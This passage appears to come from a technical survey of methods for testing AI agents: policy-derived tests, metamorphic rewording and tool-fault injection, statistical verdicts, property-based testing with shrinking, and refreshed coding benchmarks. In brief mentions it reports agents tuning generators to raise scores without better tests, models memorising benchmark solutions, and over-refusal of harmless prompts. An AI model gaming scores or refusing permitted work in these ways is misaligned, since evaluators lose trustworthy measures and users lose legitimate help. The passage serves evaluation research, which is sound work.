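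AdaT²'s clearest advantage is that a larger share of the failures it reports are real. On the unaltered agents, a human expert confirmed 12 of the 15 failures reported by AdaT²'s valid tests, but only 6 of 18 for AgentEval, which matches the rate of about one in three in the earlier study. The expert was one of the researchers and knew which suite each failure came from. AgentEval found more confirmed failures per test, with 6 from 350 tests compared with AdaT²'s 12 from 1,176.

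Both methods usually test only one side of a rule. Fewer than a quarter of the boundaries had tests with both a request that the agent should grant and one that it should refuse. An agent that refused every cancellation would pass all the cancellation tests that expect a refusal.

### Tests from other sources

A team with access to the policy document can generate tests from its rules. In *EDGEGEN*, from the software company SAP, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the rules and keep the five most important. The model then combines them into at most 32 sets and discards the contradictory ones. Another model searches the database for a customer and a booking that fit. In one resulting task, a customer wants to cancel part of an uninsured economy booking long after the 24-hour limit, and the agent must refuse and explain why.

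EDGEGEN takes its rules from the policy, so it can test for checks that the agent never makes. But it can extract rules incorrectly. One rule forbade passengers from exceeding their free baggage allowance, although the airline sells extra bags for $50 each.

Abichandani and colleagues used the generated tasks to improve agents and did not count the faults the tasks exposed. They trained small models on successful runs of these tasks, and one model, Qwen2.5-3b, improved its average progress score from 0.26 to 0.37 on ten airline tasks written by people. However, the grading of the generated tasks was lenient. When people checked ten airline runs graded as successful, they found only six correct, and on a second benchmark only four of ten.

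*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) generates test scenarios from tool specifications alone, which are easier to obtain than policies. A language model uses the tools' names, descriptions and parameters to invent a user's request, the tool calls that should answer it, and the data the tools would return. The researchers generated 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, and a judge model gave the tool calls an average score of 0.911 out of 1 for correctness. The most common error was a wrong parameter value. This score rates the scenarios, and the study did not use them to look for faults in agents. A cancellation tool's specification may also omit the rule that the customer must agree first, so tests built from it can easily miss the checks that AgentEval targets.

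Neo, which eBay built to test a chatbot for its sellers, varies the customer instead. Before each message, it draws the customer's intent, mood on a scale from −10 to +10, and whether the customer follows up, repeats the question or changes the subject. In *NEO*, Wang, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had Neo and six human testers each produce 120 malicious questions. The human testers triggered seven failures in about five hours, and Neo triggered four in half an hour. Every failure came from questions that mixed several kinds of attack. The human testers asked 33 of these and Neo asked 24, so their success rates on them were close, at 21% and 17%.

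The method that found the most real faults starts with a list of features, such as "reply to an email". *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing agents that handle email, files or staff questions. For the email feature, one model wrote a test in which the agent had to reply with quarterly projections. A second model found that no projections existed and added them to the setup. After the run, SpecOps checked the sent mail folder and found that the agent had signed its reply "[your name]". AgentEval could have checked this only if the agent had shown the email in the chat.

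In 99 tests, at an average cost of $0.73 each, SpecOps reported 164 real bugs, made 15 false reports and missed 26 bugs that occurred during its runs. Its reports were correct 92% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for AgentEval, but most of this difference probably comes from the agents they tested. The agents SpecOps tested had more than one bug per test on average, whereas fewer than 5% of AgentEval's boundary runs contained a confirmed fault. SpecOps made about 15 false reports per 100 tests, compared with at most eight for AgentEval.

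## ReliabilityBench: rewording tasks and making tools fail

Each of AgentEval's tests needs an expected result, and the model that writes the tests sometimes gets it wrong. Metamorphic testing doesn't need one, because the tester runs the system on two related inputs and checks whether the results are consistent with each other. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses this idea to test agents on reworded tasks, and also makes their tools fail during the tasks.

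### Checking one run against another

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and explains it with the example of squaring a number. Someone who cannot work out the square of 48,217 still knows that −48,217 must have the same square. If a program returns different squares for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong. This rule is a metamorphic relation, which states how a result should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

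One relation can check any number of inputs, which helps when right answers are hard to find. Finding the lowest fare for a trip with two stops may mean searching thousands of combinations. Even without knowing that fare, a tester can check that "the cheapest way to Lisbon on Friday" and "the lowest Friday fare to Lisbon" lead to the same booking. Other relations require the agent's choice to change. If the price of the cheapest flight rises above that of the next cheapest, the agent should choose the other flight.

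A relation misses errors that affect both runs alike. If the agent overlooks the same cheap flight under both wordings, the bookings match and the test passes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the same problem in models that repeat the same false claim however the question is phrased.

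### One booking in two wordings

An agent can reach the same goal by different routes and describe it in different words, so Gupta's relation concerns only the final state of the database. Each task has a starting state S₀ and a verifier v, a program that returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If the original wording leads to the final state S and the new wording to S′, the relation requires

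v(S₀, S) = v(S₀, S′).

In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for Bob. The database holds two flights, BA-200 at 500 and AA-500 at 300. The verifier checks that AA-500 has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. A reworded version might read: "Bob flew BA last time and liked it. He has to get from London to Paris on Jan 5, so find him the lowest fare." The agent may now search twice or look up BA-200 first, but it should still book AA-500.

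ReliabilityBench's verifier already contains the right answer, so rewording a task saves the work of writing new answers, but someone still has to write the first one. The verifier also makes the test stricter than the relation alone. Two failed bookings satisfy the equation, since 0 = 0, but ReliabilityBench counts both as failures. A team without a verifier could compare the two reservations directly, but would miss such cases.

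### Making the tools fail

ReliabilityBench places a fault injector between the agent and its tools. At each call, the injector returns either the real response or, with a set probability, a fault. The fault may be a timeout, a rate limit error (a refusal because the agent has sent too many requests), partial data, outdated data, or a changed format, as when a software update renames a field. This kind of testing comes from chaos engineering, in which companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to see whether the rest keeps working.

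Gupta combines repetition, rewording and faults in one function, the reliability surface R(k, ε, λ). It is the average across tasks of pass^k at a given level of rewording and faults:

- k is the number of runs that must all succeed.
- ε is the level of rewording. At 0 the task keeps its original wording. At 0.1 it gets synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements. At 0.2 it also gets irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through.
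- λ is the level of faults. At 0 the tools work normally, and at 0.2 about 17.5% of calls go wrong.

The values of ε are labels for bundles of changes, so 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much rewording as 0.1. The effect of λ depends on task length. At a fault rate of 17.5% per call, a task with two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has a 62% chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same effect in its own fault tests. A comparison between short and long tasks therefore partly measures how many faults occurred in each.

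### 155 and 141 out of 160

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. The 20 tasks were split evenly among scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With three levels of rewording, two levels of faults, two agent designs and two runs per condition, each model completed 480 episodes. Another 320 episodes compared different types of fault, bringing the total across both models to 1,280.

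With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 episodes) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. With GPT-4o, it fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each group of 160 episodes includes both fault levels, so the 96.9% already includes runs with failing tools, although one of the paper's captions describes it as the rate without faults.

The experiment suggests that rewording can hurt performance, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. If all 160 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.8-point fall would run from about 3 to 14 points. But each task supplies eight of the episodes, and an agent that misreads a task once will probably misread it again. Two tasks that began to fail nearly every time could account for all 14 failures that rewording added. In that case, only 2 of the 20 tasks would be affected, which is compatible with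 anything from 3% to 30% of such tasks being vulnerable.

The comparisons between faults are weaker still. Gupta names rate limits as the most damaging fault because they led to 75 successes out of 80, compared with 77 for a mixture of faults, a difference of 2.5 points. Gupta also concludes that ReAct copes better with faults than Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

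### Newer agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. In separate runs, they injected faults with a probability of 0.2 or changed the tools' naming and data formats. For each kind of change, they divided the success rate under that change by the rate under normal conditions and capped the result at 1.

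Most models scored near the maximum when faults were introduced and when formats changed, so these tests no longer separate them well. Sensitivity to rewording still varied widely, and the latest models generally improved only modestly. The score may understate this sensitivity because it compares averages. An agent that fails three tasks after rewording but solves three others that it previously failed scores 1, although six results have changed. Comparing results task by task would reveal all six changes.

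The scores with faults may be high partly because the faults were easy to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks, using six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. In a further test, telling two of the models to check every tool result made no measurable difference.

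The wrong values hardly affected the final state. After such a fault, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Only removing a tool clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing what it does. An airline agent that reads a refund as $140 instead of $180 may cancel the right booking but tell the customer the wrong amount, and ReliabilityBench's verifier would pass that run.

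Mazumder and Lia (2026) found the same kind of failure in *AgentCheck*. Their tool records a run and repeats it with one tool response altered, so a developer can test a fix against exactly the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong output. A larger model may not help. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) covers 1,350 combinations of agent, task and fault condition, and found that the larger of two gpt-oss models kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

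A fault can also change what the agent should do. If outdated prices make BA-200 look cheaper, an agent that books it has followed the only data it had, but the verifier marks the booking as wrong. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates new pass criteria after altering a tool's response, so an agent can pass by telling the user that the data is incomplete. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best configuration scored 74.8%. However, only 182 of the 580 scenarios had altered responses, and some of those contained planted instructions or excessive data rather than faults.

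### How many violations are real faults

None of these agent studies had people check whether each violated relation was a real fault. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) did so for language models without tools. It applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks, such as answering questions about a text and judging its sentiment. The models violated the relation in 18% of 561,267 test executions, each of which compared an original input with at least one altered version.

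*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes one such violation. GPT-4o was given a text saying that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", since the text doesn't mention any. After the tool added some spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

The researchers then checked a sample of violations by hand (937 according to the paper's introduction, 967 according to its results) and found that about 62% were real faults. They took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations that rarely failed counted as much as those that failed often. A team running the full set would see a different mix of violations, and the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

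Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the meaning when they should have preserved it, as when a simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others changed too little when the relation required a different answer. The other main cause was faulty comparison of outputs. A program that measured similarity in meaning sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a phrase that meant the same thing, and it treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles I and Charles II were related.

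Agents that change a database largely avoid the second cause, because a program can compare two bookings exactly, but the first still applies. If a rewording turns "cancel my Friday flight" into "cancel my Friday trip", an agent that also cancels the return flight may have done nothing wrong. So someone has to read the rewordings, or at least those behind the reported failures.

Cho and colleagues also had reference answers, so they could count the wrong answers that the relations missed. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of cases, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation still held. Some of these answers were probably acceptable, because the reference data for one task listed only one of several valid answers. In another 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so a conventional test on the original input would have passed.

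Some violations also happen by chance. The researchers reran 99,099 violated tests nine more times, and 38% of them failed in at most five of the ten runs. The problem is worse for agents. In Kraishan's experiment, a relation that required identical final states would have been violated in more than a third of the pairs in which nothing had changed. A tester therefore has to run each wording several times and compare the failure rates.

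### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule for deciding when there have been enough runs. The tester chooses a required success rate, such as 85%, and runs the task n times. From the observed success rate p, a program calculates the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate lies:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

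The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85% and fails if the whole interval is below 85%. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. The first three rows of the table follow Bhardwaj's example, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs.

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
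| 200 | 180 (90%) | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 50 | 36 (72%) | 58.3% to 82.5% | Fail |

Agents far from the required rate need fewer runs than those close to it. But a team can't recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it likes the result, because each extra check adds a chance of error. AgentAssay offers a sequential test that updates the evidence after each run and stops at limits set in advance. By Bhardwaj's formulas, telling a 90% agent from an 80% one takes about 54 runs on average, whichever of the two the agent is. The paper's own example gives 52 and 34 runs for the two cases.

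Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs, and the same calculation applies to two wordings of a task. If rewording lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 215 runs of each wording for a 90% chance of detecting the drop.

The evidence for AgentAssay is thin. It comes from one independent researcher, who built the tool and tested it on five models in 7,605 runs. The main result is that "behavioural fingerprints", numerical summaries of features such as tool use and output length, detected changes 86% of the time (79% in other passages of the paper), while pass/fail testing detected none. But every run in that comparison passed, so pass/fail testing had no drop in success to detect. The study doesn't show that the changes in the fingerprints affected users.

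Bhardwaj also reports that the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than a fixed 100. This was again because every run passed, and an agent that sometimes fails would usually need more. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation. The three-way verdict doesn't depend on these results, since the Wilson interval dates from 1927, but it assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent doesn't change between them. If the provider updates the model halfway through 200 runs, the interval describes a mixture of two agents.

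## Property-based testing: checking rules on generated inputs

Property-based testing usually checks each run on its own against a rule that must hold for every valid input, whereas ReliabilityBench's relation compares two runs. A developer writes the rule, called a property, and a program generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a widely used similar tool for Python.

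### The method on a small function

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty sorting function. The function takes the first number in a list, puts smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, and sorts each group in the same way. Any later numbers equal to the first go into neither group, so they are missing from the result. A unit test, which checks one input against its expected output, could easily miss this bug. For example, given 3, 1, 2, the function correctly returns 1, 2, 3.

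For a sorting function, the property is that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The tester can check this without knowing the right output for any particular list. Both parts of the property are necessary. For example, a function that turns 7, 7 into a single 7 would pass a check for order alone.

In general, a function f accepts only some inputs, and a precondition pre describes which ones. The property P must satisfy

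for every x: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x)).

No program can try every list, so a generator draws a sample, by default 100 inputs in Hypothesis. Random lists of whole numbers are enough for the sorting function, but many functions need inputs with more structure. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search tree, in which every label to the left of a node must be smaller than the node's own and every label to the right must be larger. A generator that draws arbitrary trees and discards the invalid ones will discard most of them. A generator that builds only valid trees avoids this but is harder to write.

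Suppose the generator draws 7, −3, 7, 12 and the function returns −3, 7, 12. This input is a counterexample, and the tool shrinks it by removing parts and running the function again. The function still loses a 7 when the −3 and the 12 are removed, so the tool leaves them out. It keeps both 7s because the function works when either one is removed. The tool then tries simpler values and ends with the list 0, 0, which draws the developer's attention to repeated numbers.

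Goldstein and colleagues conducted 30 interviews about property-based testing at the trading firm Jane Street, mostly with experienced users. In ten of the interviews, developers said it had found bugs they had not found in other ways. The main difficulties were writing properties and generators, and knowing whether the tests were any good. Language models could write many of the properties and generators.

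### X-PBT: models test programs that models wrote

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-PBT, in which language models write property-based tests for programs written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs as solutions to short exercises from two public collections, MBPP+ and HumanEval. Of the programs that passed the exercises' unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property. MBPP+ also has a held-out test suite, and 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that passed both the unit tests and this suite still failed a property.

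A failed property doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. The property may require something the exercise doesn't, or the exercise's reference solution may be wrong. When Holloway and colleagues examined the failures by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions. If a reference solution mishandles empty lists and the unit tests take their expected outputs from it, a program with the same mistake passes them. The failure rates therefore measure how often programs and properties conflict, and the share of programs with real faults may be lower.

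A model that tests its own programs could also bias the results. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that removes duplicates, meaning every number that appears more than once. A model may think it should keep one copy of each. If the same model writes the property, the property will probably contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. Holloway and colleagues therefore had different models take turns writing the tests in a round-robin, and found that self-bias did not explain the failure rates. Some faulty programs may still have passed, because a round-robin cannot reveal a misreading that all the models share.

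Properties complement fixed examples rather than replacing them. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) compares the two on 16 faulty programs written by models. Each approach caught 11, and together they caught 13. In one case, the property-based test missed a fault because its generator produced only numbers from 1 upwards, which excluded the boundary value that would have exposed it. Properties can also be incomplete. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) reports that properties for the original MBPP and HumanEval exercises left out 9% to 13% of the constraints.

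### How well models write properties

Three further studies measure how well models do this work on conventional programs, such as Python libraries or databases. The agent is the tester in all three, so the results don't measure how reliable agents themselves are.

For PBT-Bench, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided the bugs into 100 problems. The agent receives a library, its documentation and its existing tests, which don't detect the bugs. It must work out from the documentation how the library should behave and write tests that check this. A bug counts as found if a test fails on the faulty library and passes when only that bug is fixed. Eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs when the prompt told them to use Hypothesis and cover several documented rules. The researchers later added a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8. For five of the nine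 models, the table compares results under the Hypothesis prompt with results under an open-ended prompt, which asked only for a test that fails.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Prompt for property-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

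Opus 4.8 did badly under the open-ended prompt because it stopped after exposing one bug, which was all the prompt required. Its score doubled when the prompt required more, so a team that wants thorough tests has to request them in the prompt.

Most of the misses under the other prompt came from the generator. In a sample of these failures, 31% occurred because the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% because the range of values was wrong. Property-based tests can in principle find all the bugs in the study, and Jing and colleagues say a high score is not evidence of finding bugs in real software.

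In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) looked for unknown bugs in 100 Python packages by giving Claude Opus 4.1 a six-step prompt. The agent reads the code and its documentation, proposes properties the code is supposed to have, then writes and runs tests for them. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault, then reports a bug or revises the test. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers had a model grade them all, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and judged 56% of these valid and 32% worth reporting to the package's maintainers.

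One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a numerical computing library, that sometimes returned negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones. The maintainers accepted a fix. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter but sometimes returned a weekday instead of a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. The documentation doesn't always make clear whether a behavior is a bug, and the two researchers who judged the sample often disagreed at first. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

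Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. This is probably too low, because it applies the 56% validity rate to all 984 reports, including the one-fifth that the model graded lowest.

In October 2026, Naziri, Qin and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, went beyond Python libraries, using the same prompt with Claude Opus 5 to test ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

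Only 24 of the 180 reports concern crashes, hangs or similar errors. The rest concern wrong results, which nobody would notice without a rule that correct results must follow. In the ArangoDB database, for example, a function that replaces text returned nothing instead of an empty string when its input was empty. The property that exposed this bug required the function to agree with Python's own replacement function.

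The low rejection rate is largely due to filtering. A model first discarded failures that looked like false alarms, and the researchers then reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. When they examined 30 unfiltered failures from another part of the study, only nine were real bugs. With such a small sample, the true share could be from 17% to 48%, but a team that reads every failure without filtering should expect more false alarms than bugs.

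Agents are also weaker than specialised tools at producing unusual inputs. MetaMut, which looks for compiler crashes by altering existing programs, found 23 in GCC and Clang. The agent's tests found four, none of which MetaMut had found. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, using specialised tools to generate the inputs and models to supply the properties.

Models may also write properties that are true but too weak. If the only rule for a sorting function is that its output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To find such weaknesses, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, use a second agent to write wrong programs that still satisfy the property. Generators can have a similar problem. In *Ephyra*, Keles (2026) found 349 bugs in 14 systems with the help of agents that wrote generators, but reports that an agent tuning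 a generator to a score can raise the score without making the tests any better at finding bugs.

### A property for a whole agent

The same method could test the airline's agent. Its rule is that there must be no cancellation without prior confirmation, and as a property of the trace this becomes:

Whenever the agent cancels a booking, it has first told the customer that it will cancel that booking and on what terms, the customer has then agreed, and she has not withdrawn her agreement before the cancellation.

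The property applies to every conversation, however many bookings or messages it contains. The airline could also enforce it with a runtime monitor while real customers use the agent.

The generator has to produce a database and a customer. It might draw one to three bookings, a fare and a fee for each, and a delay for the cancellation tool. It then draws a list of moves for the customer, such as agreeing, agreeing conditionally, changing her mind, switching to another booking or asking about luggage. A template or a language model turns each move into a message.

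This makes the check easier than it would be on real conversations. The generator sets the move, so if the wording matches it, the checker doesn't have to infer that "fine, as long as there's no fee" is a conditional agreement. It still has to detect whether the agent stated the booking and the terms. Searching the agent's messages for the booking code and the refund amount would work in many cases, but a message that contains both may not be a request for confirmation.

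An agent that never cancels anything satisfies the property. The airline therefore needs a second property requiring the agent to cancel the booking by the end if the customer has agreed, the policy allows the cancellation and she does not change her mind. Engineers call a rule that something bad never happens a safety property, and a rule that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

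Suppose an agent breaks the confirmation rule in a generated conversation with three bookings, a $60 fee, a slow tool and a question about luggage. A shrinker would remove these one by one. It might end with two bookings and a customer who agrees to cancel one, then says she meant the other. The agent cancels the other booking without asking again. The developer would no longer have to wonder whether the fee or the luggage question mattered. The shrinker also has to keep the conversation coherent, because a customer cannot switch to a booking that the shrinker has deleted.

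### Shrinking when runs vary

The sorting function fails every time it receives 0, 0, but an agent may fail in only some runs of the same conversation. Suppose the failure appears in 30% of runs. The shrinker removes the luggage question and runs the conversation once. Even if the question was irrelevant, there is a 70% chance that this run goes well, and the shrinker would wrongly put the question back. With nine independent runs, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

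1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96,

or 96%. If the shrinker tries 40 shorter conversations, it may need up to 360 runs instead of 40. It can stop as soon as a conversation fails, which takes about three runs on average at a 30% failure rate, but a conversation that no longer fails always costs the full nine. Small errors also add up. If ten parts of the conversation are irrelevant, the chance of recognising all ten is only about 66%.

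Accepting a shorter conversation after a single failure creates the opposite problem. If the deletion removed the main cause and the agent now fails in just 2% of runs, nine runs will still include at least one failure about 17% of the time. The shrinker would then keep a conversation that rarely fails when the developer reruns it. To avoid this, the shrinker has to compare failure rates, which takes many more runs. It must also check that the agent is still failing in the same way.

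In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) built shrinkers that do both for machines whose behaviour varies. The shrinkers run each test several times, group the failures by type, and accept a shorter test only if it reproduces the chosen type often enough. Because this is slow, faster versions make several cuts on limited evidence, check the result thoroughly later, and backtrack if that check fails.

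They tried the approach on a lift controller, a wheeled robot and a robot arm steered by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals because shrinking had removed events that added random variation. If the same happened with the airline's agent, a failure that occurs in 30% of runs might occur in 60% as the conversation got shorter, and each further shrinking step would need fewer runs. But none of the three systems holds a conversation or calls tools, so these results are only a reason to try the approach on the airline's agent.

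Standard tools don't handle such variation well. According to Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* page, Hypothesis cannot shrink a failure unless the generator does the same thing each time an input is replayed. A simulated customer whose next message depends on the agent's last reply would break this requirement. A team could generate the customer's moves in advance, but the agent's behavior would still vary. An older version of Hypothesis did not try to shrink intermittent failures, as its own tests in Debian's *test_flakiness.py* show.

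### Trials on agents so far

No published trial seems to have applied both a generator and a shrinker to a whole agent, with its language model running, and measured how many faults they find. Researchers have tried parts of the method separately. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), a model generates safety scenarios for agents, and a program written for each scenario checks the trace and final state for one specific violation. *DDOR* (2026) uses shrinking to find the part of a prompt that makes a model refuse a harmless request, but its inputs are single prompts rather than tasks with tools.

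The closest trial leaves out the language model, which avoids the problem of varying runs. In *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST*, Wickström (2025) tested the software around the model in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. A generator produced sequences of user actions, such as sending a message, cancelling and resuming. It also simulated the replies of the tools and the model, with faults and delays, and controlled the clock, so every failure could be repeated exactly. After each sequence, the test checked that the agent had become idle, which is a liveness property, and then several safety properties.

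After about a week's work, the tests had found several bugs, most within a second of running. In one, Amp started tool calls before the model had finished sending its message, which corrupted the conversation so badly that the model's provider rejected every further request. In another, Amp sometimes failed to properly cancel a tool call that the user had approved and then immediately cancelled. An airline customer who changes her mind while the cancellation tool is slow could run into a similar fault.

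Wickström had not yet added shrinking, but he stored the random data behind each test partly so that he could add it later. If a simulation replaced the model, each shortened test would need only one run. Tests with a simulated model can show that the software carries out the model's decisions correctly, but not whether the real model would ask the customer before cancelling.

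## TestJack: writing new tests for each solution a coding agent submits

When a coding agent finishes a task, it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to a program's source code. A benchmark runs a fixed set of tests on the patched program and counts the task as solved if they all pass. Maintainers can renew an ageing benchmark by replacing its tasks, which helps if agents have already seen the solutions, or by replacing its tests, which helps if wrong patches pass. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a program, TestJack, that writes new tests to look for faults in each patch that has already passed.

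### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and the project's developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass hidden tests that the developers added with their fix, and must not break tests that passed before. The developers' fix serves as the reference solution.

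The developers wrote those tests for their own fix, so the tests may not suit other solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the problem report never names, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI had paid engineers to screen out such tasks in 2024, which produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Engineers later re-examined 138 of these that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

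Tests that are too weak raise scores instead. In SWE-Bench+, a manual audit from 2024, reviewers discounted patches that had passed only because the tests were weak or the issue report gave away the solution. According to Yao and colleagues, this cut one agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

### Replacing the tasks

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the issue report for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some benchmarks keep collecting new problems because a model cannot have memorised a problem that arose after its training.

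Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the collection of tasks. They started with about 450,000 code changes from GitHub and kept those that fixed a reported problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. A program ran the tests with and without the developers' fix, and kept the task if at least one test failed without the fix and all such tests passed with it. This left 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the benchmark. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, built SWE-bench-Live in a similar way, starting with 1,319 tasks and planning monthly updates.

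Models usually do worse on the fresh tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues tested seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, and all seven scored lower on the newer tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%. Memorised solutions may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks also come from different projects, and nobody screened them by hand, so some may be impossible to solve. Comparing tasks from different months within SWE-rebench avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, solved 21.7% of the January tasks and 21.3% of the March and April tasks. That gives no sign of memorisation, although the model's training data may have ended before January.

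Scores on refreshed tasks can also rise. On the 2026 leaderboard of SWE-rebench, Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of January's tasks and 58.5% of February's, overtaking Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been six points ahead. Between the two months, the maintainers removed a limit of 80 steps per task and began telling agents the names of some functions that the tests call, so the rise doesn't show that the model improved or that the tasks became easier. February's set had only 57 tasks. If they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the leader's score of 65.3% extends about 12 points either way, though comparisons between models on the same 57 tasks are more precise. The whole collection had grown to 860 tasks by June (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). Using more of them narrows the interval but brings back older tasks that models may have seen.

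Developers can also write tasks from scratch and keep them private, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) does with 76 of its 100 tasks. But a new task can still have weak tests. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests check the fix properly. Its judgments matched human reviewers' 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

### Where new tests should come from

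Several tools had already added tests to coding benchmarks. UTBoost (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests and generated more for them. SWE-ABS alters the reference solution and writes tests that reject the altered versions. Both write their tests before any agent submits a patch, so their tests have to be based on predictions of where agents will go wrong.

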